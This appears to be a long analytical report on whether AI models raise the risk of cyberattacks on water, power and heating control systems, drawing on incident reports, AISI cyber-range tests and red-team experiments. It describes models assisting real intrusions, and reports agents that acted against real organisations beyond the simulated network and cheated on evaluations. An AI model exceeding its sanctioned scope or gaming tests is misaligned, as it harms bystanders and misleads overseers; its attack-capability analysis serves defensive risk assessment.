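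The attackers used unsophisticated tactics, often against controllers with weak passwords or none, according to an analyst at WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The same article says the US has about 151,000 water plants, a third of which serve homes all year round. Even if the 100 systems all belonged to different residential utilities, attackers would have targeted only about one in 500 of those utilities that month. It is unclear how many of the rest are equally exposed.

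US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a firm conclusion, and by late August the government had not publicly blamed anyone for the July wave. The attackers' identity matters for a baseline because a state service has far more resources than a few hobbyists, even when both exploit the same weak passwords.

The most recent research makes the Iranian campaign look less improvised. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the group moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The group's targets were in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) draws on the same research and reports that the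 group spent 18 months building up more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, and needed no custom malware.

### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 had features of both kinds. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident-response team, the attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They struck during cold, snowy weather and did not try to extort money.

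The attackers damaged the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control the wind and solar farms. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. The operators lost contact with the farms, but these kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

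At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to destroy data across the company's computers, but security software blocked them. Suspicious activity there went back to March, nine months earlier, and included a search for industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout.

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers reached the plant through a wind farm and a private mobile-data network, then explored its systems for about a week. On 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment. Staff began restoring the controllers while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

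The attackers got in by an unusual route that CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct. They ended with a crude attack, switching controllers off and locking the staff out, which takes some knowledge of the equipment but little understanding of how a steam turbine behaves. Their reconnaissance was also incomplete, and their attempts to connect to some of the plant's motor drives failed.

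The plant's owner first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks that day. If the smaller plant had been the only target, the shutdown might still be blamed on the contractors, so crude attacks can also go unrecorded.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and other infrastructure overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) reports is linked to Russia's FSB security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

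The table compares the attacks. The ratings of process knowledge are rough judgements from what each attack did, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Attack | Known preparation | Process knowledge | Physical effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Several years | Very high | About 1,000 centrifuges out of service | Iran replaced them |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Six months or more | Moderate | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Staff closed breakers by hand |
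| Ukraine, 2016 | – | High | A fifth of Kyiv's demand unmet for about an hour | Errors in the attackers' software |
| Triton, 2017 | Almost a year or more | High | Two safe shutdowns | The safety system |
| US controllers, 2023 | – | Low | One pump stopped near Pittsburgh | Manual operation |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | About nine months | Low to moderate | 600 buildings without heat for almost two days | Repairs by staff |
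| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks | Low | No loss of generation | Farms ran without remote control |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | About a week inside the plant | Low to moderate | Turbine stopped briefly | Quick response by staff |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign, 2026 | 18 months of building servers | Low at most sites | Some disruption and financial loss | – |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | – | Low | Pressure loss and flooding | Stored water and manual operation |

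### The baseline for crude attacks

Attackers can already disrupt a plant without much skill if its owner has left controllers exposed. The exposure spares them most of the second of the five attack stages, and locking operators out of a controller requires only a little of the third and fourth. If such an attack works most of the time without AI, a model can't add much to its chance of success.

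AI could increase the number of attacks by taking over the repetitive work. This is easier when targets share equipment, and the FBI and EPA notice warns that contractors often install similar setups for many customers, so a method that works on one may work on the others. Human attackers have already been targeting a wider range of equipment. Between April and July, the agencies expanded their warning from one manufacturer's controllers to those of at least three.

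The 2023 campaign is a better baseline for attacks without AI than 2026 as a whole, because it predates today's capable models and still compromised dozens of controllers. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how many attempts failed. Language models were cheap and capable by the time of the July wave, and nobody has shown how much those attackers used them. In Poland, CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written most of the data-wiping script that hit the manufacturing company. One part of the script, apparently meant to save time, made it slower.

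### The role of process expertise

Stuxnet is the only attack in the table known to have destroyed a large amount of process equipment, and its makers knew the process extremely well. The attackers behind Triton and the 2016 blackout probably had state backing, but they failed at the last stages. This supports the idea that manipulating a process precisely and sustaining the harm has been a bottleneck. We can't tell from four cases of state sabotage how much of the difficulty came from missing knowledge, which a model might supply, and how much came from the lack of a realistic place to test.

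Several of the other attacks fit this idea less well. The most troubling evidence comes from the Iranian campaign, which mostly relied on exposed controllers. In July the agencies, now joined by the US Treasury, updated their advisory. The update describes one victim whose controller the attackers had reprogrammed (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). The new program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that the attackers had disabled important alarm and shutdown logic, so a process could become unsafe without operators knowing.

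This attack looks much more like Triton than like a defaced screen, because somebody had to read an unfamiliar program and work out which parts kept the process safe. It doesn't show that the attackers could have caused an accident of their choosing. Removing a protection takes less knowledge than creating the condition it protects against, and the advisory reports no explosion, poisoning or injury at this victim. But the attacker may not have to create the condition, since pumps fail and valves stick on their own. If a plant needs its automatic shutdown once every two years on average, and a disabled shutdown goes unnoticed for a month, there is about a 4% chance that the plant will need it during that month.

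So the bottleneck does not apply to every attack that could hurt people. A model that can explain a control program to a non-engineer might help attackers find the program's protective parts long before it could help them plan a particular accident. The July case shows that at least one group could already do some of this, with or without AI. It would be useful to know how long the work took and whether the group had an experienced engineer, but neither is public.

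The length of an outage is also a poor measure of the attacker's skill. The simple attack on Lviv's heating left people without heat for almost two days, far longer than the power cuts caused by either of the more elaborate attacks on the Ukrainian grid. How long an outage lasts depends heavily on how quickly staff can restore service and how much the system has in reserve. A full water tower can supply a town for a day without pumps, but an apartment block in January starts cooling as soon as the heating stops. An attacker with little process knowledge can do serious harm by choosing a vulnerable place and a cold week.

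Crude attacks can also cause lasting damage. Some control devices at the Polish wind and solar farms would no longer start after the attack, and repairing or replacing industrial electronics can take time. The turbines and solar panels were unharmed. The claim that lasting damage requires expertise is therefore more accurate for pumps, turbines and centrifuges than for the computers attached to them.

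Unit 42's findings show that attackers who choose their targets opportunistically can still prepare extensively. The group spent eighteen months renting and rotating servers, about as long as attackers spent preparing some bespoke attacks. It could use those servers against any exposed plant, so each new victim reduced the time and money spent per target.

Manual operation limited the harm in many of these cases, but it requires enough workers. The FBI and EPA notice lists the ability to switch to manual control among the factors that determined how badly an attack hurt a utility. A city can send workers to 14 pumping stations for a few days. If AI let attackers hit many more utilities at once, or return every week, small towns that share contractors might run out of people to send. None of the attacks so far has tested that limit, so past recoveries are a weak guide to what would happen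 if crude attacks became ten times as common.

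## Reaching control systems from an office network

A plant that keeps its controllers off the internet is safe from the simplest attacks. Someone who wants to tamper with it usually has to break into the office network, work out which machines there connect to the pumps and valves, and find a way from those machines into the control system. The intruders in the Ukrainian attack of 2015 and the Triton attack spent months on this. Much of that work is the same as hacking any office network, so AI could plausibly help with it well before it helps anyone manipulate a chemical process. The most useful public evidence comes from a break-in at a Mexican water utility and a series of British tests on simulated networks.

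### The Monterrey break-in

In January 2026 an unknown attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the same attacker compromised 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In late February, researchers at the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with those concerning the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos learned from more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

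The attacker used commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines in 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A second program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimated that AI had cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours, although the tools used already public techniques.

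The attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's internal network. Claude found a gateway, a server that passes data between the plant's control equipment and the office. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of them, but Claude worked out what the gateway was for, rated it as a valuable target and tried to get in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT network.

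This sequence doesn't fit neatly into the five attack stages, because the attacker was already inside before anyone had chosen the control systems as a target. Across the whole campaign, the attacker stole government data and civilian records, and an intruder with those interests might have passed over the gateway without recognising it. If models routinely point out industrial equipment to intruders looking for something else, some data thieves will end up attacking physical systems without having planned to. A forecast that counts only the groups already interested in water plants would miss them.

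### Dragos's assessment

Dragos concluded that the models made the attacker faster and made OT more visible, but added no new capability specific to industrial systems. It also said its investigations had not found the autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure that some public discussion describes.

Dragos sells OT security, and parts of its account help it do so. It advises plant owners that firewalls and better passwords are no longer enough and that they also need to monitor their control networks, a service it provides. It promotes the full report as the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, which overstates a failed attempt to enter one gateway. In its blog post, Dragos also calls the route that Claude developed "viable", although nobody got through it. But Dragos profits when plant owners worry, so it has little reason to play down what AI can do, and its finding of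 no new industrial capability deserves some trust.

That finding is narrow. The attacker never reached a controller, so the case could not show what Claude would have done with one. "New" also means new to the security profession. An OT engineer would have learned nothing from Claude's assessment, but this attacker gained the ability to recognise an industrial gateway and see why it mattered, which they apparently lacked before. In Monterrey, a general-purpose model filled a small part of the knowledge gap that Assante and Lee counted on to protect industrial networks.

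The size of the uplift is hard to estimate. Claude identified the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network, and Dragos says the same work takes "considerably longer" by hand, without giving a figure. The months that intruders spent in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are a poor comparison, since those teams had to learn far more than where the gateway was. A patient human might also have found it in a day or two. At the second stage, entering the control network, the attacker failed with AI and would presumably have failed without it, so the measured uplift is zero. But this was one attempt, and a single failure is consistent with almost any chance of success below 100%.

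### The British test ranges

Researchers can repeat a test attack many times under the same conditions, which investigators of real intrusions can't do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. Its office range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, with some of the steps on ordinary IT systems.

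On both ranges, the agent starts inside the network with a fixed goal, so the tests leave out choosing a target and breaking in from outside. They mainly cover the part of the second attack stage between gaining a first foothold and reaching the most important systems. Cooling Tower also covers moving into the industrial equipment. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

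AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first complete solution of the office range. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower and could not finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon solved the office range in 2 of 10 attempts and also got stuck on the IT steps of Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

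In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower, the previously unsolved industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished the office range in 6 of 10, twice the earlier version's score. This improvement came within weeks of the April result and without a new model release, so the April result did not show that industrial networks were beyond AI.

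The table lists the published results. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model and month of report, 2026 | Office range (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 16 steps on average | – |
| Mythos Preview, April | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved; stuck in the IT part |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Solved in 2 of 10 | Not solved; stuck in the IT part |
| GPT-5.5, May | Solved in 3 of 10 | – |
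| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | Solved in 6 of 10 | Solved in 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Solved in 6 of 10 | Not solved; two OT milestones |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Solved in 8 of 10 | – |

### Why the April failure said little about OT

The chances of getting through the two parts of Cooling Tower multiply, just as those of the five attack stages do:

P(finish) = P(IT) × P(OT | IT)

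If a model never gets through the IT part, its overall success rate is zero, however much it knows about PLCs. For this reason, AISI warned in its April post that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking OT.

The same version of the model had just finished a 32-step office attack three times, so this failure didn't show that it was weak at office hacking in general. Steps on different ranges vary in difficulty, and a single awkward obstacle can stop every attempt even on a range with few steps.

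The May result is more informative. Three of the ten attempts finished, so at least three got through the IT part. The model's observed success rate on the OT part is therefore between 30%, if all ten attempts reached it, and 100%, if only those three did. Even 30% is well above what someone would have expected from reading the April headline as a measure of OT skill.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so GPT-5.5's two scores on the office range, 2 and then 3 out of 10, don't show that it improved.

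### Mythos 5 and later models

The next model, Claude Mythos 5, did worse on the industrial range. Anthropic published AISI's findings in June in the model's system card, a developer's document describing a model's abilities and risks. Mythos 5 equalled the newer Mythos Preview on the office range but did not solve Cooling Tower. It completed two operational technology (OT) milestones and none of the other five. AISI drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack OT on its own.

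Chance could explain some of the difference. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but one with a rate of 7% would fail that often almost half the time, and Mythos Preview's rate could have been that low. The two versions may also differ in some skill that the range needs. Either way, the industrial result is much less stable than the office one. By June, several models could solve the office range, but only one version of one model had solved Cooling Tower.

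Results for later models mostly concern office networks. Claude Opus 5 solved the office range in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings from July that onyxdigital cites in *It was in the system card*. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. If that is right, a developer can't stop a model from getting better at crossing networks just by leaving hacking out of its training goals.

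AISI announced no further solution of Cooling Tower on its blog between May and late October. Limited access to new models may be part of the reason. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1 the strongest it had released for cyber work overall. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on its CyScenarioBench tests rose from 27% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests are no substitute for an industrial range, but the improvement makes it unlikely that the results from May and June still mark the limit of what models can do.

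### The missing defenders

AISI's ranges have no defenders. The June tests recorded alerts but no one acted on them, so an agent can try one approach after another until something works or its tokens run out. On a network where defenders respond to alerts, the same behaviour might get an intruder removed on the first day.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step gives staff a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and ending the attack. The intruder would then get through seven steps unnoticed about 70% of the time, but through 32 steps only about 19% of the time. A 30% success rate on the seven-step Cooling Tower would fall to about 21%, and a 60% success rate on the 32-step office range would fall to about 12%. Tests on an undefended range therefore overstate success most when the route to the control systems is longest.

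The real effect could be larger or smaller. The agents had no reason to avoid detection on these ranges, so their behaviour doesn't show how well they could avoid it if an attacker told them to. A more careful agent might trigger fewer alarms but need more time or tokens. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure this.

Basic protection makes a difference even without human defenders. AISI's newer range, "Doing Life", resembles the office range but adds some standard security measures, such as antivirus software on every machine. By June no model had solved it, including those that solved the unprotected network in most of their attempts. The furthest any model had got was step 21 of 23, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others, so a modest improvement might be enough to finish the range.

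An undefended range is quite realistic for some targets, such as the smaller Polish heat plant and many of the American water utilities attacked in July 2026. A small utility may have nobody watching its network at night, or at all. AISI's results are a reasonable guide to what happens once an agent is inside such a utility, but they are much too pessimistic for a large grid operator with a security team.

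The ranges also favour the attacker because their designers build in a route to the goal, so a good enough agent can always succeed. A real network may have no such route, or only one that depends on a mistake nobody has made yet. In the Monterrey case, Claude may have failed at the gateway because it lacked the skill to find a way in, or because no way in existed from where it started. A full estimate for a real plant would have to multiply the success rate on a range by the share of plants that have a comparable weakness, and that share is not known.

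To measure the most a model could do, AISI's testers also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters (*Incident Report*, 2026). The results therefore show what the underlying model can do, but the version available to the public may refuse or block the same work. AISI expects that larger token budgets would raise the scores further.

In the same incident, agents in 10 of 122 runs in July went beyond the simulated network and took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI stopped the related tests. In a separate post that month, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal by a shortcut in the test setup hasn't shown that it could cross a real network, so someone has to read the record of each successful run before counting it as evidence about plants.

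### How quickly the skill is growing

AISI also tracks progress with shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Even at the faster pace, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks rated at 8 hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its day, but AISI confirms that both Mythos Preview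 and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. It could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend.

These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The longest task is 12 hours, so the test is no longer hard enough to find the best models' limit. The doubling time of 4.7 months before Mythos Preview looks fairly solid, since leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

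The tasks cover skills an intruder needs to cross an office network, such as analysing unfamiliar programs and breaking into websites. They don't test whether a model understands chlorine dosing or steam turbines. The doubling time is therefore a reason to expect the chance of reaching a control network to grow rapidly, but it shouldn't be applied to the later stages of an attack.

Progress by the leading companies also spreads to models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the office range, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, so almost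 anyone could afford many attempts.

If that lag had held, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat that particular jump. In an early sign that they might not, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and its American counterpart at NIST tested in July, did significantly worse on the office range than the strongest models.

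## Finding flaws and building tools for industrial controllers

An attacker who has reached a control network still needs a way to control the equipment on it. Sometimes a weak password is enough, as it was at many of the American water utilities in 2026. At a better-protected plant, the attacker may have to find a flaw in a controller's own software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the device. AI models have become good at both tasks on ordinary software such as browsers and databases. There is much less evidence about controllers, and most of it suggests they are harder for AI models.

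### Progress on ordinary software

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and building tools. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

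The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as selected companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in discovery were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real.

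For controllers, exploiting flaws may matter more than finding them, because plants often leave known flaws unrepaired for years. But the tests behind Epoch AI's index mostly cover software such as browsers, websites, operating systems and digital contracts. The index leaves out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial range, because AISI had not published the model's average progress.

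The tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* use more realistic targets. One suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with its normal defences and no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of the 197 challenges, but each success meant breaking into a product in common use. The model found previously unknown flaws in a popular database server and in fully updated phones. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw.

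In another case, the developers of an open-source product had fixed a flaw but not yet released the fix to users. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fix and built a working exploit within five hours of the fix appearing. The release followed four days later. A plant that is slow to update would give an attacker with this skill much more time. Access to the product's source code helped the model, though, and controller manufacturers seldom publish theirs.

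GPT-5.6 Sol did worse against hardened targets and on long operations. It solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, but only a little over a quarter of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled that rate on the same kind of scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly on tasks that required quick decisions, and it passed only 56% of attempts at tasks that involved avoiding detection.

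### Why controllers resist automation

A controller runs on firmware, which is software stored in the device itself. The manufacturer usually distributes it as machine instructions, with little explanation of how it works and without the source code that programmers wrote. A model's training data contains a great deal about browsers but very little about any particular controller.

The lack of source code is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents received only compiled programs and had to trigger known kinds of flaw in them. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 88% of tasks, Claude in 85% and the Chinese model Kimi in 64%. Turning the triggered flaws into working exploits remained difficult. The test includes well-known open-source programs whose source code the models may have seen during training, so a manufacturer's private firmware would probably be harder.

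The lack of feedback seems more serious. When an agent's attempt fails on an ordinary server, it can read the error, look at what the program was doing and try again from a fresh copy within seconds, but a controller may just stop responding. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for flaws in operating systems, websites and firmware. They found that testing a suspected firmware flaw requires either a simulation of the device, which takes a lot of work to build, or the device itself, which is slow to test on and may be hard to get.

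Without such tests, agents raise many false alarms. In one case an agent reported a flaw in how a device protected its wireless messages. The code looked unsafe, but tests showed that the device never used it, and the agent withdrew the claim. When Bajaj and colleagues only asked an agent to point out flaws in firmware, its guesses were often wrong and hard to check.

Agents do better when they can test their ideas. *Mjolnir* (2026) reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in firmware and chip designs for roots of trust, the components a device relies on to verify its other software. The projects they examined came with testing systems, which the agents used to reproduce the flaws. This suggests that AI can find flaws in firmware when it has good feedback. But the agents also had each project's security requirements, so feedback may not fully explain the results.

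Results on practice targets can be misleading for the same reason. In *VEXAIoT* (2026), an agent completed 189 of 200 attacks (94.5%) on IoTGoat, a practice system for connected devices that its makers deliberately filled with flaws. The agent did best when an attack followed a fixed path and success was easy to recognise. This result is weak evidence of how well the agent would attack a controller without planted flaws.

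Hardware also costs money and needs someone to handle it. An agent in Bajaj and colleagues' Arizona State University project asked the researchers to buy a wireless monitoring device and recommended brands. A person then had to connect and operate the equipment.

Tests can destroy hardware too. Suppose that each risky test has a 1% chance of permanently damaging a controller. The chance of losing it within 100 tests is

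1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An agent working on a simulated device could make the same mistake and start again with little loss. Good simulators would therefore remove much of the difficulty for both attackers and defenders, and Bajaj and colleagues see building them as a promising job for agents.

### The Forescout experiment

In September 2026 Forescout, a company that sells security for industrial and other connected devices, published the most detailed public account of an AI model helping to attack a real controller. Its researchers had previously written an exploit for one controller and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar one from the same manufacturer.

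Claude started with the earlier exploit, the second controller's firmware and a physical controller to test on. It could run analysis software and send exploit attempts directly to the controller. It had no source code and could not see what was happening inside the controller as the device ran.

Claude crashed the controller but needed much longer to take control of it. It followed false leads, studied irrelevant code and ran out of working memory in several sessions. The researchers switched to a stronger Claude model, told it to ask for help when unsure and pointed it to the relevant part of the firmware. With their help, Claude worked out why its attempts kept failing, then produced two harmless demonstrations of control within 12 minutes. Forescout's head of research told Cybersecurity Dive that the model had needed a researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how.

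The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. These figures leave out the researchers' pay and the earlier work of confirming that the second controller had the flaw. One expert attending the whole final stage at an assumed $100 an hour would have cost about $850, more than the model fees.

#### The comparison with an unaided expert

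Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. This is the company's judgement, since it did not time anyone doing the job unaided. If it is right, the model made this expert no more likely to succeed and made the work slower and more expensive.

The result could be very different for someone without that expertise, who couldn't supply the details that the researchers gave Claude whenever it got stuck. A novice's chance of success without AI would be close to zero, and it might have stayed there with these models. Finding out how much people with less experience gain would require a trial in which they attempt the same job.

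The researchers later asked Claude to help extend the exploit into a tool for controlling the device remotely. One of its tests permanently disabled the controller. An attacker preparing a precise manipulation would have lost their practice equipment or, if testing on a real plant, alerted the staff. But an attacker who only wanted to shut the plant down might be satisfied with disabling the controller. The unreliability of AI tools therefore hinders precise attacks more than crude ones.

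#### How far the result generalises

This test covered one exploit on one controller, with expert users and one company's models. The work started from a known flaw and a working example, which made the job easier. Claude also pointed to what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw, but Forescout set that aside for later investigation.

By the time Forescout published the experiment, the best models could probably do more than its results suggest. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6, which several newer models had by then clearly outperformed on AISI's office range. A newer model might also have needed less help with the controller, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment.

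*PLCBench* (2026) cites earlier projects in which language models helped test controllers from several manufacturers and generated attacks that researchers tried on real devices. Forescout's account is more useful for estimating uplift because it records where the model failed and when people stepped in.

The company is most concerned that attackers might adapt one exploit many times, because manufacturers reuse software across related controllers. At Forescout's price, twenty adaptations would cost about $11,000 in fees, which many criminal groups could afford, but finding an expert to supervise all twenty would be much harder. The most useful figure from a repeat of the experiment would therefore be the hours of expert attention per controller, which Forescout did not report.

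### The Dragos contest

An AI system also did well in a 48-hour industrial security contest that Dragos ran for more than 1,000 teams in October 2025, though few of the tasks resembled Forescout's. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report that the system, CAI, solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, after briefly holding first place between the seventh and eighth hours. All the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI.

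People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it some guidance, so it was not fully autonomous. It took every hint the organisers offered, and the scores in the paper do not subtract the penalties for hints. The team running it stopped it after 24 hours, so its final position may understate what it could have done. But the eventual winners had the same score at that point, so CAI did not clearly outperform the best people even over the first day.

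Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours, which slowed the average. Without that team, CAI's advantage falls to about 18%. CAI was only 3%, or about ten minutes, faster than the fastest human team. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a later paper on the same system, nevertheless describes the result as "dominance".

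Most of CAI's points came from examining evidence such as recorded network traffic and files left by intruders, which is closer to investigating an attack than to carrying one out. Some challenges were also easy, including trivia questions and a program that contained its answer as readable text. Of the challenges CAI failed to solve, the one worth the most points was in the hardware category. The paper acknowledges that contest puzzles have known solutions, while real investigators may be looking for something that isn't there.

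The contest is good evidence that by late 2025 an AI system could read industrial network traffic and analyse suspicious programs about as quickly as strong human teams. These skills would help an attacker understand a target's equipment. The contest is much weaker evidence that the system could have broken into a controller that wasn't designed as a puzzle.

### AI-written tools in real campaigns

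Attackers have started using AI to write tools for industrial targets, with mixed results. In April 2026, the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* concluded that the code did not work and that a language model had probably generated it, though some reports presented the software as a serious danger to drinking water.

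ZionSiphon was supposed to recognise desalination plants by the software on their computers, but the program names and file locations it looked for were fictional. Its method of changing chlorine levels would have failed too. Dragos estimated that making it work would take months of research and probably a break-in at the intended victim to collect information. In its analysis, *ZionSiphon*, Nozomi Networks also found features that did not match how water plants operate, and signs that AI had written the code.

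One would expect these errors from a model that lacks documentation and can't test its work. Its output can still look plausible, and an attacker without process knowledge may not notice the errors. ZionSiphon's author may have thought the software was finished.

In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) examined 883 scripts that language models had written for attacks on controllers. In 14.2% of them, or 20.4% by a looser count, the script tried to communicate using software whose documentation did not say it was suitable for the stated manufacturer's equipment. Nearly all the mismatched scripts in a smaller sample used real software and real functions, so a check for invented names would have missed them.

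Rashid and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not prove a script would fail, and a match does not prove it would work either. Still, roughly 80% to 86% of the scripts did not contain this mistake, and an attacker with a real controller could probably find and correct many of the others.

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat* (2026), issued in August with CISA, the FBI and the US energy and environment agencies, reports that attackers were refining their tools in this way. They were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, against one manufacturer's controllers in the United States. They looked for controllers that owners had connected to the internet without enough protection, especially in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

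The agencies thought the attackers were exploring their targets and developing tools to prepare for later disruption. They named no attacker and reported no damage. They said AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but gave no measurements. The scripts relied on public software and public information about known weaknesses, so a competent programmer could have written similar ones without AI. AI would mainly make that programmer faster, but it might give much more help to someone who can't program.

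The warning is consistent with Dragos's dismissal of ZionSiphon, because the tools were built for different purposes. ZionSiphon was meant to alter a particular industrial process, which requires knowledge that seldom appears in public documents. The scripts in the August warning were meant to communicate with a widely used family of controllers, and a model can learn a good deal about those from public sources.

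The two cases also differ in the feedback attackers can get. NSA and its partners say the attackers were testing and refining their methods against specific types of controller. An attacker who runs a script against a controller exposed to the internet may be able to tell from the response whether the script worked, which saves some of the cost of buying equipment or building a simulator. Owners who disconnect their controllers from the internet therefore protect their own plants and also leave attackers fewer places to practise.

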